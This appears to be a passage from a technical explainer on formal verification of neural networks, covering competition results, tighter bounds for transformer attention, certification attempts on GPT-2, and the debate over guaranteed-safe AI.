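When a network has few inputs, a tool can split the input set into small boxes instead of splitting on neurons. This makes the lattice networks manageable. In 2025, three tools also solved all 21 problems about image generators with five inputs and up to 68 million parameters. A network that takes CIFAR images has 3,072 inputs, which would require far too many boxes.

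The size of the input set affects how many neurons are unstable. In the small network, if x1 lies in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.5, 0.5], both ReLUs are always active and y equals 2·x1, so the solver doesn't need to split into cases.

Bounds get looser as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that the width of interval bounds can grow exponentially with the number of layers. For example, if every layer replaces two numbers with their sum and difference, with no activations, then two consecutive layers double both inputs. After ten layers, inputs in [−1, 1] end up in [−32, 32], but interval arithmetic gives [−1024, 1024]. Linear bounds are exact in this example, but in a ReLU network they lose some precision at every unstable neuron.

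Finally, loose bounds are enough to prove a property with a wide margin, as the interval strips for the small network showed.

Training influences all of this. For a new benchmark in 2026, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers with certified training, allowing 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proved robust | Timed out |
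|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the networks trained for the larger change (8/255) timed out less often than those trained for 2/255, although their input sets are larger. This is probably because training for larger changes makes a network's behaviour easier to bound, though it also makes the network much less accurate. Extra width more than doubled the timeouts at 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255.

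The timeouts also make the networks harder to compare. At 2/255, the standard network is robust on between 66.0% and 72.6% of images and the wide network on between 60.3% and 74.6%, so either could be more robust. The 2,994 timeouts alone took about 35 days of machine time. Kaulen describes complete verification as a major bottleneck for progress in certified training.

### What the competition scores measure

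Because of the six-hour cap, designers must choose between few problems and short time limits. In the main ranking of 2026, the average limit per benchmark ranged from 20 seconds for the sentence classifiers to 20 minutes for VGG16. The 116-second limit for ACAS Xu is now generous. That year, PyRAT proved the "distant and slow intruder" property on each of the 45 networks in less than three seconds, not counting start-up. Reluplex had taken 110 hours for the same task. On other networks, a proof that takes an hour scores no points, so the scoring favours tools that settle easy and medium problems quickly.

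The choice of problems can also lower the scores. For the TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 and vision-transformer benchmarks, the designers removed problems that basic linear bounds could prove, so the share solved is lower than it would be for randomly chosen images.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, helps to separate the easy problems from the hard ones. It runs a standard attack and then computes linear bounds, first with CROWN's fixed slopes and then with adjusted ones. It never splits, and it ran without a graphics card. In 2026 it found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Most violations were therefore easy to find, while most proofs needed splitting or more computing power. SuperSimple also solved 149 of the 150 problems in a malware-detection benchmark, so that benchmark does little to distinguish the leading tools.

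α,β-CROWN nearly dominates the competition, with 2,344 of 2,400 points. However, *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a comparison published by Leiden University, concludes that the best earlier tools strongly complement each other. It measures each tool's marginal contribution, the number of problems a collection of tools could no longer solve without it, and its Shapley value, which averages what the tool adds over every order in which the collection could be assembled.

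For example, suppose tools A and B solve the same 90 problems and tool C solves 10 others. A and B each have a marginal contribution of 0, because either can replace the other, while C's is 10. Their Shapley values are 45, 45 and 10. A ranking by problems solved would put C last, although C is the only tool whose removal would leave some of these problems unsolved. The Leiden comparison found the same pattern in the 2022 competition, where nnenum and another verifier, PeregriNN, each solved many problems about fully connected networks that the other did not.

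The two findings are compatible. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 main benchmarks in 2026, and teams are allowed to adjust their tools' settings for each benchmark. Outside the competition, Liao and colleagues' small mixed-integer programs settled many problems that α,β-CROWN left undecided. Someone with a new network therefore has good reason to try several tools.

A few of the highest scores may be unreliable. In 2025, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so their results conflict on at least 19 problems. NNV has a mode that offers only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the next-best tool proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed problems with known counterexamples, so it is unlikely to expose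 false proofs.

### Splitting the work across graphics cards

Computing linear bounds requires the network's weights and the coefficients of the bounds to fit in a graphics card's memory. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods used to train large models to split this memory load between two cards.

In the first, called tensor parallelism, each card stores half of the weights and coefficients and does half of the computation. This nearly halved peak memory for a network with one hidden layer and more than a billion weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin did not report whether the bounds for this network were tight enough to prove anything. To avoid extra communication, the method replaces some linear bounds with intervals, which makes the final bounds very loose in deeper networks.

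In the second, called fully sharded data parallelism, each card stores half of the weights. Just before calculating a layer, the cards exchange halves so that each has the full matrix, and afterwards they discard the half they received. Each card performs the same arithmetic as a single card would, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks, rather than by half, because each card still holds all the coefficients.

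| Network | Method | Task | One card | Each of two cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 262,144 neurons | Tensor | Bounds only | 26.8 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 4 layers of 4,096 | Fully sharded | Bounds only | 3.8 GB | 2.5 GB |
| 4 layers of 8,192 | Fully sharded | Bounds only | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB |
| 8 layers of 4,096 | Fully sharded | Bounds only | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB |
| 6 layers of 256 (MNIST) | Fully sharded | Branch and bound | 1.537 GB | 1.541 GB |
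| Large CIFAR-100 network | Fully sharded | Adjusted slopes, no splitting needed | 4.61 GB | 4.64 GB |

The last two rows show no saving because α-CROWN stores an adjustable slope for every neuron, and branch and bound needs a separate set of slopes for every case it processes at once. In the MNIST network, the weights take up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. In the large CIFAR-100 network, the weights take up about 95 megabytes and the slopes more than 4 gigabytes. Sharing the weights then only adds the overhead of exchanging them. An early test that suggested a 27-fold saving during branch and bound compared two versions that were processing different numbers of cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin say the next step is to spread the slopes across cards.

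### What more hardware can buy

When memory is the limit, more hardware helps directly, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin expect diminishing returns from adding cards under the second method, because every card would still have to hold the coefficients. A tool can reduce the memory needed for slopes by processing fewer cases at a time. On the MNIST network, cutting the batch from 4,096 cases to 512 reduced peak memory from 1.5 gigabytes to 0.2. Smaller batches require more passes, however, so verification takes longer.

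When search is the limit, adding hardware helps much less. Different cases are independent, so a thousand machines can examine nearly a thousand times as many. But if each further split doubles the number of open cases, a thousandfold increase allows only about ten more splits. If a tool divides the input set into boxes, the same increase lets it use boxes about 32 times narrower in each direction for a network with two inputs, and 4 times narrower for one with five. With 3,072 inputs, the increase is enough to halve the ranges of only ten of them.

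PyRAT ran on a machine without a graphics card in 2025 and on one with a card in 2026. The share of problems it solved rose from 21% to 84% on the database and video-streaming networks, but only from 51.5% to 55% on TinyImageNet, and it fell from 41.5% to 35% on the vision transformers. The tool and some of the problems also changed, so the card may not account for all of the differences.

A better algorithm can speed up verification as much as a faster machine can. The α,β-CROWN team reports that its Clip-and-Verify method, which discards parts of the input set that cannot contain a violation, cut total running time by more than half on a set of stability problems.

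Loose relaxations are the hardest limit to overcome with hardware, because a faster computer only computes the same bound sooner. Salman and colleagues used 22 processor-years of computation on single-neuron relaxations, and on some networks most of the gap remained. Extra computing power helps only if a tool uses it for a tighter relaxation, such as one that links several neurons, or for more splitting, which brings back the exponential growth in cases.

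## Could any of these translations work for large language models?

Large language models use an architecture called the transformer. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, is the largest transformer whose output anyone has tried to verify over a whole set of inputs, as far as the researchers involved know. That attempt relied partly on sampling. Transformers are hard to verify both because of their size and because they contain operations that the networks in earlier sections mostly lack.

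### What a transformer adds

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. An attention layer computes three further lists for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer compares its query with the key of each token j that it can see. It multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, which gives a score s_j (after scaling by a constant). The softmax function turns the n scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

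a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n)).

The output is the weighted average of the values, a_1·v_1 + … + a_n·v_n. A layer usually has several such units, called heads, that run in parallel.

In a ReLU network, every multiplication has a fixed weight on one side, so splitting the network into cases makes it linear in each one. Attention also multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, and no finite list of cases makes a product of two variables linear.

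Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so a small change can have a large effect when the numbers are nearly equal. For example, it turns (0.1, −0.1) into (1, −1) and (−0.1, 0.1) into (−1, 1).

Text is also discrete. If each of 20 words has eight synonyms, there are 9^20 possible sentences, more than 10^19. A box around the embeddings covers all of these sentences, but it also contains points that correspond to no text. Finally, the model produces one token at a time, usually choosing at random among the likely ones, and runs again with that token added to its input. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows more than 10^600 responses of 128 tokens.

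### Why bounds on products widen

Suppose one coordinate of a query is q = 1 + x and the matching coordinate of a key is k = 1 − x, with x in [−1, 1]. Their product is 1 − x², which is never more than 1. But q and k each range over [0, 2], so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

Linear bounds do better only if the verifier combines them well. Since k is at most 2 and q is never negative, qk ≤ 2q, and likewise qk ≤ 2k. Each bound reaches 4 at one end of the range. Their average is q + k, which always equals 2, so the product is at most 2. This is still twice the true maximum.

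Bounds widen even when the two factors are independent and the verifier makes no error. If q and k both lie in [9, 11], their product lies in [81, 121], so an uncertainty of 10% grows to about 20%. Each head of GPT-2 adds up 64 such products for every score. The softmax then magnifies the uncertainty, since a score s known only to within ±1 lets e^s vary by a factor of about 7. The head multiplies the softmax weights by values that are also uncertain, and the model repeats the process in 12 layers.

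### The competition's vision transformers

A vision transformer treats patches of an image as tokens. The annual verification competition has included two since 2023. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) explains that the designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The two models have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, three attention heads and two or three layers. One cuts each CIFAR-10 image into 4 patches and the other into 16. The designers also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear operation after training.

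The tools have 100 seconds per image to determine whether the predicted class stays the same when every pixel may change by up to 1/255. The best tools settled a little over 60% of these problems in 2025 and 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that the networks are 59.8% and 62.2% accurate on unaltered images, so even a complete set of proofs would be about fairly poor classifiers. The competition's image generators also include transformers, but they have only five inputs.

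### Better bounds for attention

Several papers from 2026 tighten individual steps. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start from the fact that earlier verifiers always used the same one of the two linear bounds on a product. The smaller of the two bounds in the example can be written with a ReLU:

min(2q, 2k) = 2q − ReLU(2q − 2k).

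A verifier can then bound this ReLU from below by a line with any slope α between 0 and 1, as α-CROWN does for ordinary neurons. Slopes of 0 and 1 give the original bounds, and 0.5 gives q + k. Liu and colleagues tested a version that picks the slope by a rule and one that searches for the best slope. They used 1,400 problems on ten models that classify the sentiment of a sentence, including TinyBERT, a compressed language model. For each problem, they looked for the largest change to the embeddings of selected words that provably leaves the classification the same. Their methods certified larger changes than the earlier verifier on most problems, but took longer.

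A verifier can also bound the softmax more precisely by requiring its weights to add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have values 0, 1 and 3, and each e^s lies between 1 and 2. Each weight then lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Bounding the weights separately gives an output of at most 0.5·1 + 0.5·3 = 2, and requiring them to add up to 1 lowers this to 1.8. The true maximum is 1.75, which occurs when e^s is 2 for the third token and 1 for the others.

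Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove that the exact answer always comes from giving the highest-valued tokens their largest scores and the rest their smallest. The verifier therefore only has to sort the tokens by value and find the best cut-off between the two groups. With 128 tokens, that leaves 129 candidates instead of 2^128. The result is the tightest possible bound for a verifier that knows only a separate range for each score.

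They tested it on small attention models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, allowing each pixel to change by 0.03. On images cut into 16 patches, it found proofs for 77.8% of the correctly classified images, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. With all ten digits, however, it found proofs for only 1.2%, compared with 0.1% for CROWN. Their attention bound took less than a tenth of a second per problem, while α-CROWN took a few seconds and a branch-and-bound tool several minutes. Input length was a more serious obstacle. On artificial attention problems, the method certified 18% of problems with 4 tokens, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more.

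Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi say transformers are hard to verify because of the softmax, whereas Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, blames the product of queries and keys. The first claim is about existing tools, which lose precision at the softmax, although an efficient exact method exists once the score ranges are fixed. The second is about how hard the problem itself is. Ataei proves that finding a head's exact worst case is NP-hard if the query can vary, even with only two tokens. With a fixed query, it takes polynomial time.

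Ataei's certificate extends the semidefinite relaxation with constraints for the exponential function. Its error shrinks with the square of the permitted change, so halving the change cuts the error to a quarter, while the distance the output can move only halves. The certificate was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN on every attention head of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. These bounds cover slight changes to the inputs of one head at a time, rather than the whole model, which has 144 heads with other layers between them.

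### From single heads to GPT-2's output

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, went further by using polynomial zonotopes, which can represent the product 1 − x² exactly and so lose nothing in the example above. Passing these sets through one layer after another still creates too many terms. The method therefore approximates all the earlier layers together by a single linear function around the original input, keeps that function's most important terms and puts everything else into an error term.

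The table shows their main results. "Attack limit" is the share of cases in which an attack failed, so no sound method could certify more.

| Model and property | Largest change per coordinate | Certified | Attack limit | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny: same sentiment label | 0.002 | 95% | 98% | 0.7 s |
| GPT-2 small: top next token stays ahead of 19 rivals | 0.002 | 90% | 90% | 18 s |
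| GPT-2 small, second layer: same token gets the most attention | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 s |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), second layer: same property | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 2,700 s |

Zhang and colleagues certified 90% of inputs when they compared GPT-2's top token with 19 rivals, but only 40% (20 of 50) when they compared it with the whole vocabulary. The permitted changes, 0.001 to 0.002, reach only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest other token, so these results do not cover replacing even one word. The second-layer tests on GPT-2 small used inputs of 6,144 numbers, or eight tokens.

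Most of the results in the table are not proofs by the definition used so far, although the paper calls all its results sound. The error term for the linear approximation is estimated by sampling, then multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Samples can miss the worst case, so the true error could exceed the estimate even with the safety factor. A rigorous formula for the error exists, but on a four-layer test model it gave a value at least 75 times the sampled one. Far fewer inputs would probably pass if that formula were used. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests, which is good evidence that the sampled figures are usually large enough.

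Most of these bounds also ignore rounding. They assume the model computes with exact real numbers, while companies usually run language models in formats of 16 bits or fewer. Murray's certifier does account for rounding, but it could not prove anything in 16-bit precision, even for small image classifiers.

### Contexts of any length

A transformer's attention uses every earlier token, so verifying it takes more work as the text gets longer. Recurrent models such as Mamba instead compress the text into a state of fixed size. In the simplest case, the state is a single number h, which each token changes to a·h + u. If a is 0.5 and u always lies in [0.9, 1.1], then any h in [1.8, 2.2] stays in that range no matter how many tokens follow, so one calculation covers texts of every length.

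Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, prove when this works. For Mamba and a simpler design called minGRU, the repeated updates do not themselves loosen the intervals, although computing a and u does. Intervals can fail completely for other recurrent designs that rotate their state. In one example, each step turns a two-number state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 15%, yet the enclosing box grows by 20%. This happens because a tilted box needs a larger upright box around it, a problem that discs avoid.

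The guarantees cover limited kinds of text. The main guarantee covers a passage repeated any number of times before a document, with small changes allowed at every position. Another covers any text made from a given set of tokens, but it was mostly informative only when the set had one token. Models also had to be trained specifically to get these guarantees. On one task, small minGRU-type models kept most of their certificates and stayed above 80% accuracy, but two of three Mamba models fell below 78%.

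### Translating a transformer into an automaton

In October 2026, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, proposed a different translation. A weighted automaton has a matrix M for every token. It starts with a row of numbers λ, multiplies it by the matrix of each token in turn and finishes with a column μ, so its output for a text w_1 … w_n is

λ · M(w_1) · M(w_2) · … · M(w_n) · μ.

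Algorithms for comparing and analysing such automata already exist. If a language model could be translated into one, those algorithms would apply to it.

The first step rewrites one attention layer as a recurrence. It keeps two quantities: g, the logarithm of the sum of e^s so far, and f, the weighted average of the values so far. A new token with score s and value v changes them to

- g′ = log(e^g + e^s)
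- f′ = (e^g·f + e^s·v) / (e^g + e^s).

After the last token, f equals the output of the attention layer. The published construction then divides f by e^g, but the formula is only correct without this division. For example, with two scores of 0 and values 1 and 3, f is 2, which is the correct average, and dividing it by e^g, which is also 2, wrongly gives 1.

A more important restriction is that all the scores depend on the last token's query, so the recurrence has to start again whenever a new token changes the query. The paper's model has one layer and no information about word positions, so a query depends only on the token itself. One recurrence for each entry in the vocabulary would therefore be enough. In a second layer, the query depends on the whole preceding text, and no finite list of recurrences covers every case.

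The second step is to fit an automaton to the outputs of the recurrence. This involves filling in a table that has a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each cell contains the model's output for the text made by joining that beginning and ending. If the table has rank r, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same r rows, an automaton with r states can reproduce the model exactly.

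Attention generally does not have this property. Suppose the vocabulary is a and b, all scores are equal, and the values are 0 for a and 1 for b. The layer then outputs the share of b's in the text. For i a's followed by j b's, this share is j/(i + j). The rank of a table of these fractions grows without limit as the table gets larger, so no weighted automaton can compute even this simple average for texts of every length.

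Agarwal and colleagues therefore limit the beginnings and endings to θ tokens each, and their error bound covers texts of up to θ tokens. But filling in the table requires running the model on every such text and on many longer ones. Anyone who can do that can check a property of each short text directly, without an automaton. For GPT-2's vocabulary and a limit of two tokens, the table would have about 6 × 10^18 cells. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge the exponential growth and have not implemented the method on a real transformer.

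For longer texts, the paper offers only a guarantee about total probability, which depends on long texts being rare. This guarantee allows the model to produce harmful texts that the automaton never produces. For example, if the distance between their distributions is 0.01, the model can give a set of harmful texts a probability of 0.005 when the automaton gives them 0.

### Bounds on the probability of a bad response

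Much larger models can be analyzed if the analysis doesn't have to cover every input. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) fix a single prompt and ask how likely the model is to give a harmful response. They identify harmful responses with an automatic check, which can be as simple as a list of forbidden words.

The possible responses form a tree, with one branch for each next token. The model assigns each branch a probability, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its path. The method uses the model's internal values to choose the branches that look most likely to turn harmful, then adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. The true probability of a harmful response is at least this sum, even if the method chooses branches poorly.

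The table shows results for two prompts about making an explosive, with randomness at the ordinary setting (a temperature of 1.0) and a budget of 1,000 generated tokens:

| Model | Certain lower bound | Upper bound, 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 2 × 10^−14 | 26% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 4 × 10^−7 | 5.2% |

The lower bound is certain, and it shows that the model can misbehave. A safety claim needs the upper bound, which comes from random sampling and could be wrong. The upper bound is so high for Phi-4 because the budget allowed only about 12 complete responses. If n sampled responses are all harmless, the upper bound is about 3.7/n, so lowering it to one in a million would take about 3.7 million harmless responses. Even then, the result would hold for only one prompt.

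The tree could in principle also give a guaranteed upper bound, equal to 1 minus the total probability of the complete harmless responses found. But the probability of harmless responses is usually spread over far too many of them to add up.

### Proofs built on understanding a model

The methods described so far treat a network as a list of operations. Another approach is to first work out what a trained model does internally, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, and then use that explanation to shorten a proof.

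In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4 inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer can try them all. The models worked by attending most to the largest number and copying it. A proof based on this explanation can bound how much the other numbers interfere in the worst case, which takes far fewer steps than trying every combination.

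Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees of the model's accuracy, but a more faithful explanation of the model gave a stronger guarantee for the same proof length. The main obstacle was noise in the weights that no explanation accounted for. A proof has to assume that this noise always acts in the worst possible direction, and the errors add up from one step to the next.

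Later studies have stayed with small models. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks trained to combine permutations of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. These guarantees cover average accuracy over all inputs, so they permit some wrong answers.

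Verification can also test an explanation. Interpretability researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that detect repeated words. Zhang and colleagues checked both on 60 sentences, allowing each coordinate to change by 0.0005. They proved that one head kept its attention on the same token in every sentence, but could prove this for the other head in only 1.7% of them. The method needs no sampled error term for the first layer.

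### What property would "harmless" be?

Even if a verifier could handle a large language model, the user would still have to state what property to prove. Proving local robustness, for example, doesn't help if the model's original answer was harmful.

Checking for forbidden words is precise, but it doesn't measure whether a response is harmful. In one test, Nazeri and colleagues used a prompt asking for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and counted any response that mentioned Scapy, a general networking library, as harmful. One of those responses warned that such hacking is illegal before naming Scapy. A response that gave real help without using a listed word would count as harmless.

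A trained classifier can judge meaning better, but the specification is then itself a neural network that makes errors. A proof would show only that the model never produces text the classifier rejects, so the model could still produce harmful text that the classifier misses. Small verified classifiers may be more useful as filters. They could screen messages before a larger model sees them, as was suggested with the competition's sentence-classification benchmark, although the guarantee would cover only the filter.

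Finding the right classifier would not be enough, because harm depends on what happens after the model responds. The same paragraph about drug doses can help a nurse and endanger someone else. A user can also split a dangerous project into questions that each look innocent. A definition of harm that covered these cases would have to describe people and the world as well as text.

### The debate over guaranteed-safe AI

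*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof can guarantee an upper limit on the probability of harm.

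Some researchers argue that testing cannot justify confidence in very capable systems, because the worst failures may occur only in situations that nobody tested. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already have to support their safety claims with quantitative evidence.

Under the proposal, a large language model could, for example, write a control program together with a proof that the program is safe. A small, trusted checker would examine the proof, and the program would run only if the proof passed. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, as with the certificates made of weighted sums. The model itself would not need to be verified, however large or opaque it was.

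In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. A proof about a machine holds only as far as the model of the machine is accurate, and the dangers that worry people most involve systems that nobody can model well. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require predicting its effects on the human body. It would also be hard to measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods, and does not expect advances in AI to remove these limits soon enough.

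Supporters reply that a world model can cover a range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen. If the wind is hard to predict, the model can allow any wind up to a stated speed, and the proof covers every wind speed in that range. A monitor can check whether the real wind stays within the limit and hand control to a simpler backup system if it does not. This works when people know which quantities matter and can put limits on them. It does not resolve Dickson's DNA example, where nobody knows a safe limit to assume.

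The approach is most promising for software, where the world to be modeled is itself a formal system. A proof that a program never reads another user's files needs no model of human biology, though it assumes that the hardware works as described. The engineering may also be getting easier, as the quick development of Vibecheck with an AI agent suggests. But easier proofs don't supply the measurements and models that Dickson says are missing.

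Verification of neural networks that control physical systems still has a long way to go. Tools in the closed-loop competition struggle with a pole balanced on a cart, even though its physics is known exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues would reply that an AI system could design a controller that is easy to verify, so verifiers wouldn't have to work with whatever training produced. The robot-navigation results partly support this, since the tools verified the controller trained for robustness much faster than the ordinary one.

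Another objection is that a system that may act only with a proof is less useful, because it cannot take the many good actions that it cannot prove safe. A competitor without that restriction may also be faster and cheaper. Supporters can answer that proofs are needed only where a failure would be catastrophic, such as in running a power grid. A general-purpose assistant is harder to verify this way because it produces advice and there is no control program to check. The world model would have to predict what people do after reading the advice.
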